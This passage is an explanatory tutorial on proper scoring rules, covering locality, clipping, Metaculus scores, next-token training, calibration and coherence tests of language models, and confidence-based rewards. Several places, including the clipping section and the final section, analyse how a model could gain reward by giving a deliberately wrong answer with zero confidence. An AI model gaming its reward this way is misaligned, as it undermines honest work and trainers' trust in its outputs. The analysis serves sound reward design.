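If we hold q₁ fixed and vary q₂, adjusting the probability of an away win to keep the total at 1, the left side stays the same. So x·f₂′(x) must be the same for every value x that q₂ can take. We can make q₁ as small as we like, so this covers every x between 0 and 1. Repeating the argument for the other pairs gives one constant λ for all three outcomes. Each function therefore has slope λ/x, so it equals λ ln x plus a constant.

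With two outcomes, fixing q₁ also fixes q₂, so the equation only links the slope of f₁ at x to the slope of f₂ at 1 − x. Many pairs of functions satisfy it. Every rule for yes/no questions is local, because the probability pᵢ reported for the outcome that happened determines the whole report. The one-term Brier loss, for example, is (1 − pᵢ)².

Dawid and colleagues also study a looser kind of locality, in which the score may depend on the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes. Some rules of this kind use only ratios of probabilities, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the probabilities' total, which the log score requires. If a language model's probabilities for the letters A, B and C total only 0.90, and the evaluator forgets to divide by that total, every log loss is 0.105 too high.

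### Is locality desirable?

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues for the log score. He calls a rule *implausible* if one report can give the actual outcome arbitrarily many times as much probability as another and still get the worse score. His main examples concern continuous quantities, but the Brier score has the same property for the football match. If the home side wins, the report (0.10, 0.90, 0) has a Brier loss of 1.62 and the report (0.01, 0.495, 0.495) has a loss of 1.47, although the first gave the home win ten times as much probability. The log score ranks the first report higher, with losses of 2.30 and 4.61.

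A defender of the Brier score can reply that this concerns a single match, and that over many matches a strictly proper rule still favours whoever knows the true chances. Du answers that real forecasters never know them exactly. When every forecaster is somewhat wrong, two strictly proper rules can rank them differently, so properness can't settle which rule to use. He recommends that evaluators always include the log score, because its differences can be clearly interpreted as ratios of probabilities.

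The main argument against locality is that, with three or more outcomes, any strictly proper local rule allows infinite penalties. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) cites the economist Reinhard Selten's criticism that the log score is unbounded and too sensitive to small changes in a report. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, Selten (1998) shows that only the Brier score, up to scaling and constants, has four properties he considers desirable. The log score and the Brier score are thus each the only rule to satisfy a particular list of attractive axioms, and the choice between the lists depends on what the evaluator will use the scores for.

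A local rule gives no credit for near misses, such as a forecast that put most of its probability one degree away from the actual temperature. People sometimes object to local rules for this reason, but the Brier score gives no such credit either. Wanting to credit near misses is a reason to use a rule designed for ordered outcomes.

### Reports of zero

If a forecaster reports a probability of zero for something that then happens, their average log score is minus infinity, however well they did on the other questions. Two forecasters who each made one such error tie, even if one was otherwise far better. Very small positive probabilities lower the score much less, because each further division by ten subtracts only 2.3. A report of one in a million scores −13.8 when the event happens, which lowers the average over a thousand questions by 0.014.

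The infinite penalty can be defended on principle. Someone who really gives an away win no chance should be willing to bet against it at any odds, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The log score's sensitivity to small probabilities is useful for rare events. Reporting 1 in 100 for an accident with a chance of 1 in 1,000 lowers the expected log score about 40 times as much as reporting 0.509 for a fair coin, whereas the Brier score penalizes the two errors equally. Metaculus cites this sensitivity to explain its preference for log scores, since one of its main goals is to forecast rare events with serious consequences.

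A reported probability of zero is often just the result of rounding or of counting too few sampled answers, so evaluators commonly *clip* reports, treating anything below 0.001 as 0.001 and anything above 0.999 as 0.999. This limits the loss on a yes/no question to about 6.9.

A clipped rule for yes/no questions is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the chance is 0.0002 gets the same score for every report between 0 and 0.001, and so has no reason to prefer the honest one. The graph of G has a straight segment at each end.

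With three or more outcomes, clipping each probability separately can make the rule improper. Suppose a forecaster believes the chances of three outcomes are 0.5, 0.498 and 0.002, and the evaluator raises any probability below 0.001 to 0.001. If the forecaster reports zero for the third outcome, the clipping limits the fall in its expected score to 0.0014. Dividing the 0.002 between the other two outcomes raises its expected score by 0.0020. With this limit, the forecaster gains by falsely reporting zero for any outcome whose chance it believes is below about 0.0027. The evaluator can prevent this by scaling the larger probabilities down after raising the small ones, so that the total is 1 again.

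The choice of limit can also change how forecasters rank. Suppose forecaster A has an average loss of 0.30 on 99 questions and, on the hundredth, reports zero for the event that happens, while forecaster B has an average loss of 0.35 on all hundred. If neither limit changes any other report, A's average is 0.343 with a limit of 0.01 and 0.366 with a limit of 0.001. A therefore ranks ahead of B only with the limit of 0.01, so the evaluator should choose the limit before seeing any outcomes.

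Clipping doesn't solve every problem caused by large penalties. For example, if a language model's reward is one point for a right answer plus the log score of its stated confidence, the model can sometimes earn more reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence in it.

### Wrongly resolved questions

So far we have assumed that the recorded outcome is the true one. Paleka and colleagues point out that the betting platform Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or controversial ways. They also cite error rates of 1% to 5% for an automated system that decided answers using the search tool Perplexity.

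In their model, each recorded answer is wrong with probability η. An event with a true chance of p then enters the records as "yes" with probability

η + (1 − 2η)p

and that is the report with the best expected score. If η is 1%, nobody should report less than 0.01, even for an event that is practically impossible.

In an example from Paleka and colleagues, the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the error rate is η. A forecaster who reports the true chances exactly has an expected log loss of 1/2 + η. Another forecaster *clamps* its reports, never going below t or above 1 − t. The best limit is t = 2η/(1 + 2η), which lowers the expected loss by 2η − ln(1 + 2η). Reports clamped at this limit score better than the true chances for any η between 0 and 1/2.

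The gain is small in this example. With 5% errors, the best limit is 0.091, and it lowers the loss by 0.0047, from 0.55. With 1% errors, the gain is only 0.0002. The gain is larger for questions with chances near 0 or 1, but an even spread contains few of them. If an event has a true chance of 0.001 and the error rate is 1%, reporting 0.011 instead of 0.001 lowers the expected log loss from 0.077 to 0.060, or by about a fifth. Under the Brier score, the same change lowers the expected loss by only 0.0001.

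Paleka and colleagues say that errors in the recorded answers make scoring rules "not strictly proper". More exactly, the log score is still strictly proper for predicting the recorded answer, but the forecaster was asked to predict the actual outcome. An evaluator who uses the log score on rare events should recheck the answers behind every forecaster's largest losses.

### How Metaculus uses log scores

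Metaculus bases its scores on the log score and accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. Its *Baseline score* rescales the log score so that a report of 50% gets 0 and a perfect report gets 100. For a yes/no question the formula is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to what happened. The best possible score is 99.9 and the worst is −897. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% expects 28 points from reporting 80%, 21 from reporting 90% and −34 from reporting 99%.

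The *Peer score* is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. The forecaster can't affect what the others report, so subtracting their average doesn't change the forecaster's incentives. A gap of 10 points between two forecasters means one gave the outcome about 10% more probability. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, in a Metaculus tournament for forecasting bots in autumn 2025, the five best bots with *scaffolding* (software around the model that organises its research and reasoning) beat versions without it by 5 to 11 Peer points per question. On a typical question, the bots with scaffolding gave the outcome roughly 5% to 12% more probability.

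Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period for which a question is scheduled to be open. If the question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero. This protects honest reporting, though it can seem unfair to people who were right. Suppose a ten-day question has an even chance of resolving "yes" after the first day, and otherwise resolves "no" at the end. If the platform averaged only over the days before resolution, the first day's score would make up the whole average after a "yes" but only a tenth of it after a "no". A forecaster would then maximize their expected score by reporting 91% on the first day, even though the probability of "yes" is 50%.

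Prizes can still distort reports. In an example by Paleka and colleagues, a hidden coin decides whether every question in a contest has a 2/3 chance of "yes" or every question has a 1/3 chance. Reporting 1/2 throughout gives a log loss of 0.69 either way. Reporting 2/3 throughout gives an expected loss of 0.64 or 0.87, depending on the coin, which is worse on average. But in a long contest, someone who guesses the coin correctly and reports 2/3 or 1/3 to match will almost certainly beat an honest forecaster who reports 1/2.

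### Next-token training

Developers pretrain language models on the log score. Training adjusts the model's token probabilities to lower its average log loss on the tokens that come next in the training text. Machine-learning researchers call this average the *cross-entropy loss*. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so the token losses add up to the log loss for the text.

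Locality makes the log score practical for whole texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. Computing the Brier score would require summing the squares of all their probabilities, while the log score requires only the probability of the text that occurred.

Shao and colleagues avoided that sum by applying other strictly proper rules to each token separately. They trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with the log score, the Brier score and the spherical score, a strictly proper rule that also depends on the whole report. Models trained with the log score learned fastest and gave the best results, and those trained with the Brier score did worst. One explanation they suggest is that the log score has larger gradients early in training. With a vocabulary of 32,000, an untrained model gives the right token a probability of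 about 1/32,000. Raising that token's logit, the number the model converts into a probability, then reduces the log loss about 16,000 times as fast as the Brier loss.

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, with each of the three rules. On average, the other two rules each scored more than 3 points higher than the log score on BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with human translations. Higher BLEU scores don't show that the probabilities were better, because BLEU grades only a single translation, found by searching for a highly probable one. In a smaller translation model, the log score fell sharply while BLEU rose.

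### Calibration over answers

Because the log score is strictly proper, a model with the lowest possible expected loss would match the true distribution of the next token in the kind of text it was trained on. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, so calibration over tokens is also calibration over answers. Open questions are harder because "Paris", "It's Paris" and many longer sentences express the same answer.

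Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain how next-token training can produce calibration over meanings as well. They group a model's possible responses by meaning and take the total probability of the largest group as its confidence. Suppose the model's confidence is 70% on each of a set of questions, but the largest group is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every response in that group by 6/7, and of every other response by 4/3, would lower the log loss by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment can lower its log loss.

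The rest of the explanation is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy for the model to learn. This adjustment should be easy if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how it will divide its probability among the possible answers. They therefore expected *base models*, which have had only pretraining, to be well calibrated when they answer directly. They did not expect good calibration after reinforcement learning, or when a model reasons at length before answering.

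They tested this in more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics questions, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each question they drew 50 responses at temperature 1. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones. Models with further training were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example responses with the log loss were better calibrated than a version also trained with Direct Preference Optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred response in each of many pairs. Base models that reasoned before solving mathematics problems were underconfident. On school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

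These results support using sampled answers from a base model as a probability report, at least for short factual questions. They provide little evidence about the percentages a chatbot writes, because most chatbots have had further training and a written percentage is a different kind of report. Calibration also doesn't show that a model's confidence is higher on easy questions than on hard ones. The main experiments tested only the confidence in the most common answer, so the probabilities of the other answers could be wrong.

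A low average log loss can also hide errors in uncommon situations. If a type of question makes up one millionth of the training text, even a large divergence on it hardly changes the average. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests models more directly by calculating the probability that their output satisfies a stated condition. Its case studies found systematic failures that standard metrics do not easily capture, including some that were worse in larger models.

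## The spherical score and what "additive" means

The Brier score corrects the linear score's reward for exaggeration by subtracting a charge. The *spherical score* divides instead:

S(p, i) = pᵢ / ‖p‖, where ‖p‖ = √(p₁² + … + pₙ²)

The quantity ‖p‖ is the length of the report, seen as an arrow from the origin to the point (p₁, …, pₙ). Dividing the report by ‖p‖ gives an arrow of length 1. With three outcomes, the tips of such arrows lie on a sphere. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Roby introduced the rule in psychology in 1964.

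The honest report on the football match has length √0.38, or about 0.616. The table shows the scores of the three reports when the true chances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Higher scores are better, and all scores lie between 0 and 1.

| Report | Home win | Draw | Away win | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.811 | 0.487 | 0.324 | 0.616 |
| Overconfident (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
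| Nearly flat (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.589 | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.580 |

Reporting one third for every result always gives 0.577, so the overconfident forecaster again does worse than someone who knows nothing about football.

### Derivation and proof

The spherical score comes from the function G(p) = ‖p‖, which is convex by the triangle inequality, since the length of a mixture of two vectors is at most the same mixture of their lengths. The slope of G in direction i is gᵢ(p) = pᵢ/‖p‖, so g(p)·p is the sum of the squares divided by ‖p‖, which equals ‖p‖. G(p) and g(p)·p therefore cancel in the McCarthy–Savage formula, as they did for the modal-guess rule, and the score when outcome i occurs is the slope pᵢ/‖p‖.

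For strict properness, take a forecaster who believes q and reports p. Its expected score is q·p/‖p‖. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that q·p ≤ ‖q‖‖p‖, so

S(p; q) = q·p/‖p‖ ≤ ‖q‖

The honest report achieves ‖q‖ exactly. Equality requires p to point in the same direction as q. Two lists that point in the same direction and both add up to 1 are identical, so the honest report is the only best one.

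The expected score also equals ‖q‖ times the cosine of the angle between belief and report, so the loss from a misreport grows with that angle. The overconfident report is about 35 degrees from the true chances, and the nearly flat one is about 20 degrees from them.

Since only the direction matters, doubling every number in a report leaves the score unchanged. An evaluator can therefore score a language model's raw letter probabilities without first dividing by their total. Dawid and colleagues start from a general version of this fact, which is that every differentiable proper rule for finitely many outcomes is the gradient of a function that scales in proportion to its input, as the length does. This is hard to see from the usual formula for the Brier score, which assumes that the report adds up to 1.

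### Sums over outcomes

A rule is *additive over outcomes* if its score is a sum of terms, one per outcome, each depending only on that outcome's reported probability and whether it occurred. The Brier loss has this form by definition, and its term for outcome j is (pⱼ − yⱼ)².

The log loss is additive too. The obvious way to split it is to let the outcome that occurred contribute −ln p and the others nothing. But a forecaster graded separately on each number would then report 1 for everything. A better split has the term p − ln p for the outcome that occurred and p for each of the others, and subtracts 1 from the total:

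L(p, i) = p₁ + … + pₙ − ln pᵢ − 1

For the honest report after a home win, the terms are 1.193, 0.3 and 0.2, and subtracting 1 from their sum leaves 0.693, the ordinary log loss. The two versions agree whenever the report adds up to 1, but in the new one each term is strictly proper by itself. If a forecaster believes that an outcome has probability q and reports p, the expected value of its term is p − q ln p. The slope of this expected value in p is 1 − q/p, which is negative below q and positive above it, so the expected value is smallest at p = q.

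The same recipe produces many other rules. Choose a smooth, strictly convex function φ of one variable and let G be the sum of φ(pⱼ) over the outcomes. The McCarthy–Savage formula then gives

S(p, i) = φ′(pᵢ) + Σ[φ(pⱼ) − pⱼφ′(pⱼ)]

With φ(x) = x² this is the Brier score up to a constant, and with φ(x) = x ln x it is the log score in the form above. Parry and colleagues call these *separable Bregman* rules. They report a theorem of Dawid's that these are the only proper rules that can be written as a function of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus a term that depends on the whole report but not on the outcome.

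On yes/no questions every rule is additive, because a single number fixes the whole report. The spherical score shows that a strictly proper rule for three outcomes, such as a home win, a draw and an away win, need not be. Under an additive rule, the away win contributes the same term to a forecaster's score after a home win as after a draw, so the difference between those scores is the sum of one part that depends only on the home probability and another that depends only on the draw probability. Raising the home probability from 0 to 0.2 and lowering the away probability by the same amount must then change the difference equally whatever the draw probability is. Under the spherical score, this shift changes the difference by 0.243 if the draw has probability 0, but by 0.221 if the draw has probability 0.4.

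### Why the modal-guess rule is not additive

Under an additive rule, a forecaster's expectation of each outcome's term depends only on that outcome's probability. The expected score function G is therefore a sum of functions of one variable, so it can have a kink only where one probability passes a fixed value. For example, under a rule where the forecaster bets separately on every outcome with a reported probability above 0.4, G has its kinks where some probability equals 0.4.

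For the modal-guess rule, G is the largest probability in the report. For the football match, this G has kinks where the two largest probabilities are equal, which can happen at any value from 1/3 to 1/2.

To prove this, suppose that G were f₁(p₁) + f₂(p₂) + f₃(p₃). Where the home win has the highest probability, G equals p₁, which is a flat surface. The three functions can add up to a flat surface only if each one is a straight line over the values that its probability takes in that region. The draw's probability runs from 0 to 1/2 there, so f₂ is straight over that range. Where the draw has the highest probability, that probability runs from 1/3 to 1, and f₂ must be straight over that range too. The two ranges overlap, so f₂ is a single straight line from 0 to 1. The same holds for f₁ and f₃, which makes G flat over the whole triangle of reports. But G has kinks, so no such functions exist.

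The argument works for any larger number of outcomes. It fails for two because the ranges below and above 1/2 meet only at that point, where the function can bend.

### Sums over steps

People also call a scoring rule additive in a different sense, which concerns forecasts made in stages. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability that the home side will lead at half-time, and then a probability that it will win, given the half-time position. An evaluator can score the two steps separately and add the scores, or multiply the probabilities and score a single report on the four combinations of leading or not and winning or not.

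*Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces* (Smith and Bickel, 2020) shows that these two procedures disagree under some commonly used rules, and that the choice between them can change which forecaster ranks first. The paper also constructs rules for which the score of the joint forecast equals the sum of the scores of its marginal and conditional parts. Only the log score has this property in its strong form.

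The log score has this property because of the product rule for probabilities. The probability of leading and winning is the probability of leading times the probability of winning after leading, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum.

The ranking changes in the following example. Anna gives the home side a 0.9 probability of leading at half-time and a 0.5 probability of winning if it leads. Ben's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8. Both give the home side an even chance of winning if it isn't leading. The home side leads at half-time and wins.

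| Measure | Anna, two steps | Ben, two steps | Anna, joint | Ben, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.260 | 0.290 | 0.510 | 0.495 |
| Spherical score (higher is better) | 1.701 | 1.677 | 0.703 | 0.736 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.799 | 0.916 | 0.799 | 0.916 |

Under the Brier and spherical scores, Anna wins if the evaluator adds up the scores for each step, but Ben wins if the evaluator scores the joint report. Part of the reason is that Ben's joint report splits half its probability evenly between the two combinations without a half-time lead, which lowers his score only slightly under those rules. Both procedures are valid, since each gives an honest forecaster the best expected score, but an evaluator who uses these rules has to choose one in advance. The log score doesn't require this choice because both procedures give the same total.

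A text can be forecast one token at a time. The log losses for the tokens add up to the log loss for the whole text, but the Brier or spherical scores for the tokens do not generally add up to the corresponding score for the whole text.

The Brier score is thus additive over outcomes but not over steps. The log score is additive in both senses, and the spherical score is additive in neither.

### Reports that do not add up to 1

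Additivity over outcomes is most useful when the reported probabilities don't sum to 1. For example, an evaluator who asks a language model three separate questions about the match may get 0.6 for a home win, 0.4 for a draw and 0.2 for an away win, which sum to 1.2. An additive rule can grade each number without rescaling it.

A set of stated probabilities is *coherent* if some single probability distribution agrees with all of them. For example, a forecaster who gives 0.6 to a home win and 0.6 to "no home win" is incoherent. Exactly one of these happens, so the Brier loss over the two numbers is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. Reporting (0.5, 0.5) would have given 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way, so the forecaster could have guaranteed a lower loss without knowing anything more about the match. Statisticians say that (0.5, 0.5) *dominates* (0.6, 0.6).

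Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that this always happens. (The journal version appeared in 2009.) Take any finite list of events, and let the loss be a sum of continuous, strictly proper yes/no losses, one per event. Then:

- for every incoherent report, some coherent report has a lower loss however the events turn out
- no other report does at least as well as a coherent one in every case

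The events needn't be alternatives. In one of their examples, one event is part of another, as winning by two or more goals is part of winning. A forecaster who gives the first a probability of 0.95 and the second 0.55 is incoherent, because the first can't happen without the second. The table compares this report's Brier losses with those of the nearest coherent report, (0.75, 0.75).

| Result | (0.95, 0.55) | (0.75, 0.75) |
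|---|---|---|
| Wins by two or more | 0.205 | 0.125 |
| Wins by one | 1.105 | 0.625 |
| Does not win | 1.205 | 1.125 |

The proof is geometric. Each possible result can be written as a list of ones and zeros, and the Brier loss is the squared distance from the report to the list for the actual result. The coherent reports are exactly the weighted averages of these lists, so they form a convex shape with the lists as its corners. When an incoherent report is moved to the nearest point of this shape, the direction from that point to any corner makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction back to the original report. By Pythagoras, the move reduces the squared distance to every corner by at least the square of the distance moved. The same argument works for other rules, with the rule's own divergence in place of squared distance.

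*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) states the theorem with this guaranteed gain. For (0.6, 0.6) the guaranteed gain is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which matches the fall from 0.52 to 0.50. In the table the guaranteed gain is 0.08, and the actual gain is larger if the side wins by one.

The way the log loss is split into terms determines whether it penalizes incoherent reports. With the term p − ln p for the outcome that occurs and p for the one that doesn't, the incoherent report (0.6, 0.6) has a loss of 1.711 and the coherent report (0.5, 0.5) has a lower loss of 1.693, as the theorem requires. Under −ln pᵢ alone, the incoherent report has the lower loss, 0.511 against 0.693. An evaluator who applies −ln pᵢ to raw numbers rewards a model for inflating all its probabilities.

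The usual repair for probabilities that don't add up to 1 is to divide them by their total, but this doesn't suit every scoring rule. Dividing (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) by 1.2 gives (0.5, 0.333, 0.167), which raises the Brier loss from 0.360 to 0.389 if the home side wins. Subtracting the same amount from each number instead gives (0.533, 0.333, 0.133), which lowers the Brier loss whichever outcome occurs, in this case to 0.347. Division is the right repair for the better form of the log loss, where it replaces a penalty of 0.2 for the excess total with one of ln 1.2, or 0.182. If the evaluator instead adds up three yes/no log losses, the right repair, by a result of Hess and Levine, is to shift the logarithm of each outcome's odds by the same amount.

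If the yes/no rules are proper but not strictly proper, Predd and colleagues can guarantee only that some coherent report does at least as well as an incoherent one. Even when the rules are strictly proper, only some coherent reports dominate a given incoherent report, so a forecaster who reports (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) may still beat one who is coherent and badly wrong.

### Domination without additivity

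Philosophers have used the theorem to argue that reasonable degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. The argument is weaker if it depends on adding up losses event by event, since we don't have to measure accuracy that way. Richard Pettigrew announced a version that doesn't assume additivity, but his proof had flaws. Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss then found correct proofs at about the same time.

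*Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss 2021) requires two conditions. The scores must change continuously as a coherent report changes. The rule must also be strictly proper against all reports, including incoherent ones, so a forecaster with coherent beliefs must expect a worse score from reporting anything other than their own probabilities.

The spherical formula fails the second condition if the evaluator applies it to raw numbers. The reports (0.6, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.5) point in the same direction, so both score 0.707 whichever outcome occurs, and neither dominates the other. Because scale doesn't affect the score, the evaluator doesn't have to normalise reports first, but an evaluator who wants to penalise incoherence has to check separately that each report sums to 1.

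Domination results also depend on continuity. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) finds the weakest condition that can replace it and gives a rule for which domination fails. For two outcomes, his rule amounts to adding the modal-guess rule to the spherical score. The sum is strictly proper, but the payments jump when the report crosses one half. Just to one side of one half, the forecaster receives about 1.71 under one outcome and 0.71 under the other, and just to the other side these payments are swapped. Suppose the designer pays 1.2 for the incoherent report (0.6, 0.6), whatever the outcome. A forecaster with coherent beliefs always expects at least 1.207 from a truthful report, so they have no incentive to report (0.6, 0.6) instead. Yet no coherent report pays at least 1.2 under both outcomes, so none dominates the incoherent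 one.

### Testing whether a model's probabilities fit together

An evaluator can check coherence without knowing the outcomes, and so can use questions that nobody has answered yet. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) checks coherence this way for Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and compares it with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model.

They used 160 items from two public datasets. In 100 of them, the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it was to decide whether passages from a medical paper support the answer yes, support the answer no or leave the matter open. Each item has three possible labels, and the researchers asked ten questions about it. They asked three about each label, namely whether it applies ("is X"), whether it does not apply ("is not X") and whether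 one of the other two applies, and then asked which of the three applies. For Qwen, they took probabilities from the first token of its answer and from numbers it wrote out, but collected the written numbers only for the "is X" and "is not X" questions.

The table shows the results for the 480 pairs of "the label is X" and "the label is not X". The last row gives the average total of the three "is X" probabilities. For the written numbers, that total follows from the average Li and colleagues report for a single label.

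| Measure | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's total from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Suppose the sum of a pair differs from 1 by m. By the domination theorem, moving each number by m/2 so that they sum to 1 lowers the pair's Brier loss by m²/2, whichever label is true. The average reduction is at least 0.043 per pair for Qwen's token probabilities and at least 0.002 for Jev.

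Jev's errors are small, but they are larger than the slight variation between identical requests would produce, which is an average distance of only 0.013. The main cause is that Jev gives too much probability to single labels in yes/no questions, averaging 0.380 when exactly one label in three is correct. A calibration test on those questions would also detect this bias, but a test on the "which label" question would not, because its probabilities always add up to 1. The two formats differed by 0.091 on average for the same label, so a threshold chosen for one may not suit the other.

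A confident model could look more coherent because probabilities near 0 and 1 leave less room for error, so Li and colleagues also compared pairs where Jev's answer to "is X" was similar to the one from Qwen's token probabilities. On those pairs, the averages were 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's token probabilities, so confidence does not explain the difference.

The comparison has narrower support than the table suggests, because it covers only one language model, with its reasoning mode off, and one wording of each question. Li and colleagues did not test paraphrases, and Jev's answers to "not X" and "Y or Z", which mean the same thing here, differed by 0.060. Much of Jev's mismatch could therefore be general sensitivity to wording. Qwen's two columns also differ too much to give a single value for its coherence. Its token probabilities tend to be low for both statements, while its written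 probabilities tend to be high for both.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models with a measure that covers every logical relation among the events at once. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. For example, someone who sells one-unit bets on both sides of an event at 0.6 each collects 1.2 and pays out exactly 1, for a certain profit of 0.2, or 0.1 per unit staked. The measure is the largest such profit per unit staked, which is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent. It is also the smallest error that at least one stated probability must have, whatever the true distribution is.

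The models saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for the next day's return. Four ranges of return generate 14 events, and the researchers asked about each event in a separate session. Across 100 combinations of stock and date, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier losses varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The accuracy results are less reliable than the coherence results because some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

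In further experiments with GPT-OSS-120B, incoherence rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt also raised it, about tenfold in the worst cases, which included a note that the user's gut feeling was around 70%. Averaging five runs reduced it only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five.

Asking about all 14 events in one prompt nearly eliminated the incoherence, which suggests an easy remedy, but it may not work for every system. When Li and colleagues put all ten of their questions into one request, Jev's average distance stayed at 0.064. Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding coherence across related questions during training. Such a reward would need to be combined with a proper scoring rule, because a model that answers 1/3 to every "is X" question and 2/3 to every "is not X" question is perfectly coherent, but its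 answers give the user no information about the item.

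## Scoring one answer, or a short list, with stated confidence

The Brier, log and spherical scores all grade a report that gives a probability to every possible outcome, but many questions that people ask language models come without a list of outcomes. For example, Ukraine's next prime minister could be any of hundreds of people, and each name has several spellings.

Yes/no questions are easier because the report is a single number. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a model to read a question about a future event and write one probability, with minus the squared error as the reward. If the model doesn't write a readable number, one version of the scheme gives it −0.25, the same reward as a forecast of 0.5.

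When a model reasons before answering an open-ended question, an evaluator can't read the probability of each possible answer directly from the model. Damani and colleagues say that a full distribution over answers is sometimes more useful, but that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical. An evaluator can sample the model repeatedly and count its answers, but that takes many runs per question. Developers therefore usually ask for one answer and a confidence, or for a short list of answers with a confidence for each.

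### One answer and a confidence

Let y be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the confidence the model states. Damani and colleagues train models with the reward

y − (c − y)²

which is also what a designer gets by averaging threshold rules over every threshold. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

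p[1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

For any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating c = p. Its expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. In the football match with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected reward with honest confidence is 0.25 for "home win", 0.09 for "draw" and 0.04 for "away win". Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

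The point for a right answer is essential because the squared error alone measures only how accurate the stated confidence is, and accuracy is easiest to achieve with an answer that is sure to be wrong. If the reward were only −(c − y)², the expected reward for reporting confidence honestly would be −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for "home win" and −0.16 for "away win". A model could get 0, the highest possible reward, by naming a team that wasn't playing and reporting confidence 0.

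### Replacing the squared error with the log loss

The log score is strictly proper too, so it seems an equally good way to grade the confidence. A right answer would then earn 1 + ln c and a wrong one ln(1 − c). The honest confidence is still the best one for any given answer, and it earns

p − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H(p) is the entropy of a yes/no question whose answer is yes with probability p. The table compares H(p) with the squared error and with a reward that subtracts the squared error twice.

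| Chance of being right | 1 point minus squared error | 1 point minus twice the squared error | 1 point minus log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(The heading "1 point" refers to the point for a right answer.) If the model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt scores −0.31 on average under the log version, while a certainly wrong answer given with confidence 0 scores 0. The model therefore gets a higher expected score by writing nonsense whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With the doubled squared error, the threshold is 50%.

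Damani and colleagues work out when this happens. Suppose a right answer earns a fixed bonus λ and the reward subtracts a proper loss S(c, y). As p increases, the value of an honest answer changes at the rate

λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]

The confidence changes along with p, but a small change in it has no effect on the expected reward, because the honest confidence is already the best one. So better answers always earn at least as much as worse ones exactly when S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p. (The printed proof has some sign errors, but the condition is correct.)

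For the squared error, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. Doubling the squared error doubles the difference and raises the required bonus to 2, so a bounded loss is not sufficient by itself. For the log loss, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no bonus is large enough for every question. A large bonus does limit the problem to questions where even the best answer is very unlikely to be right. With a bonus of 5, a nonsense answer has a higher expected score than an honest attempt only when the best answer has less than about a 1.8% chance of being right.

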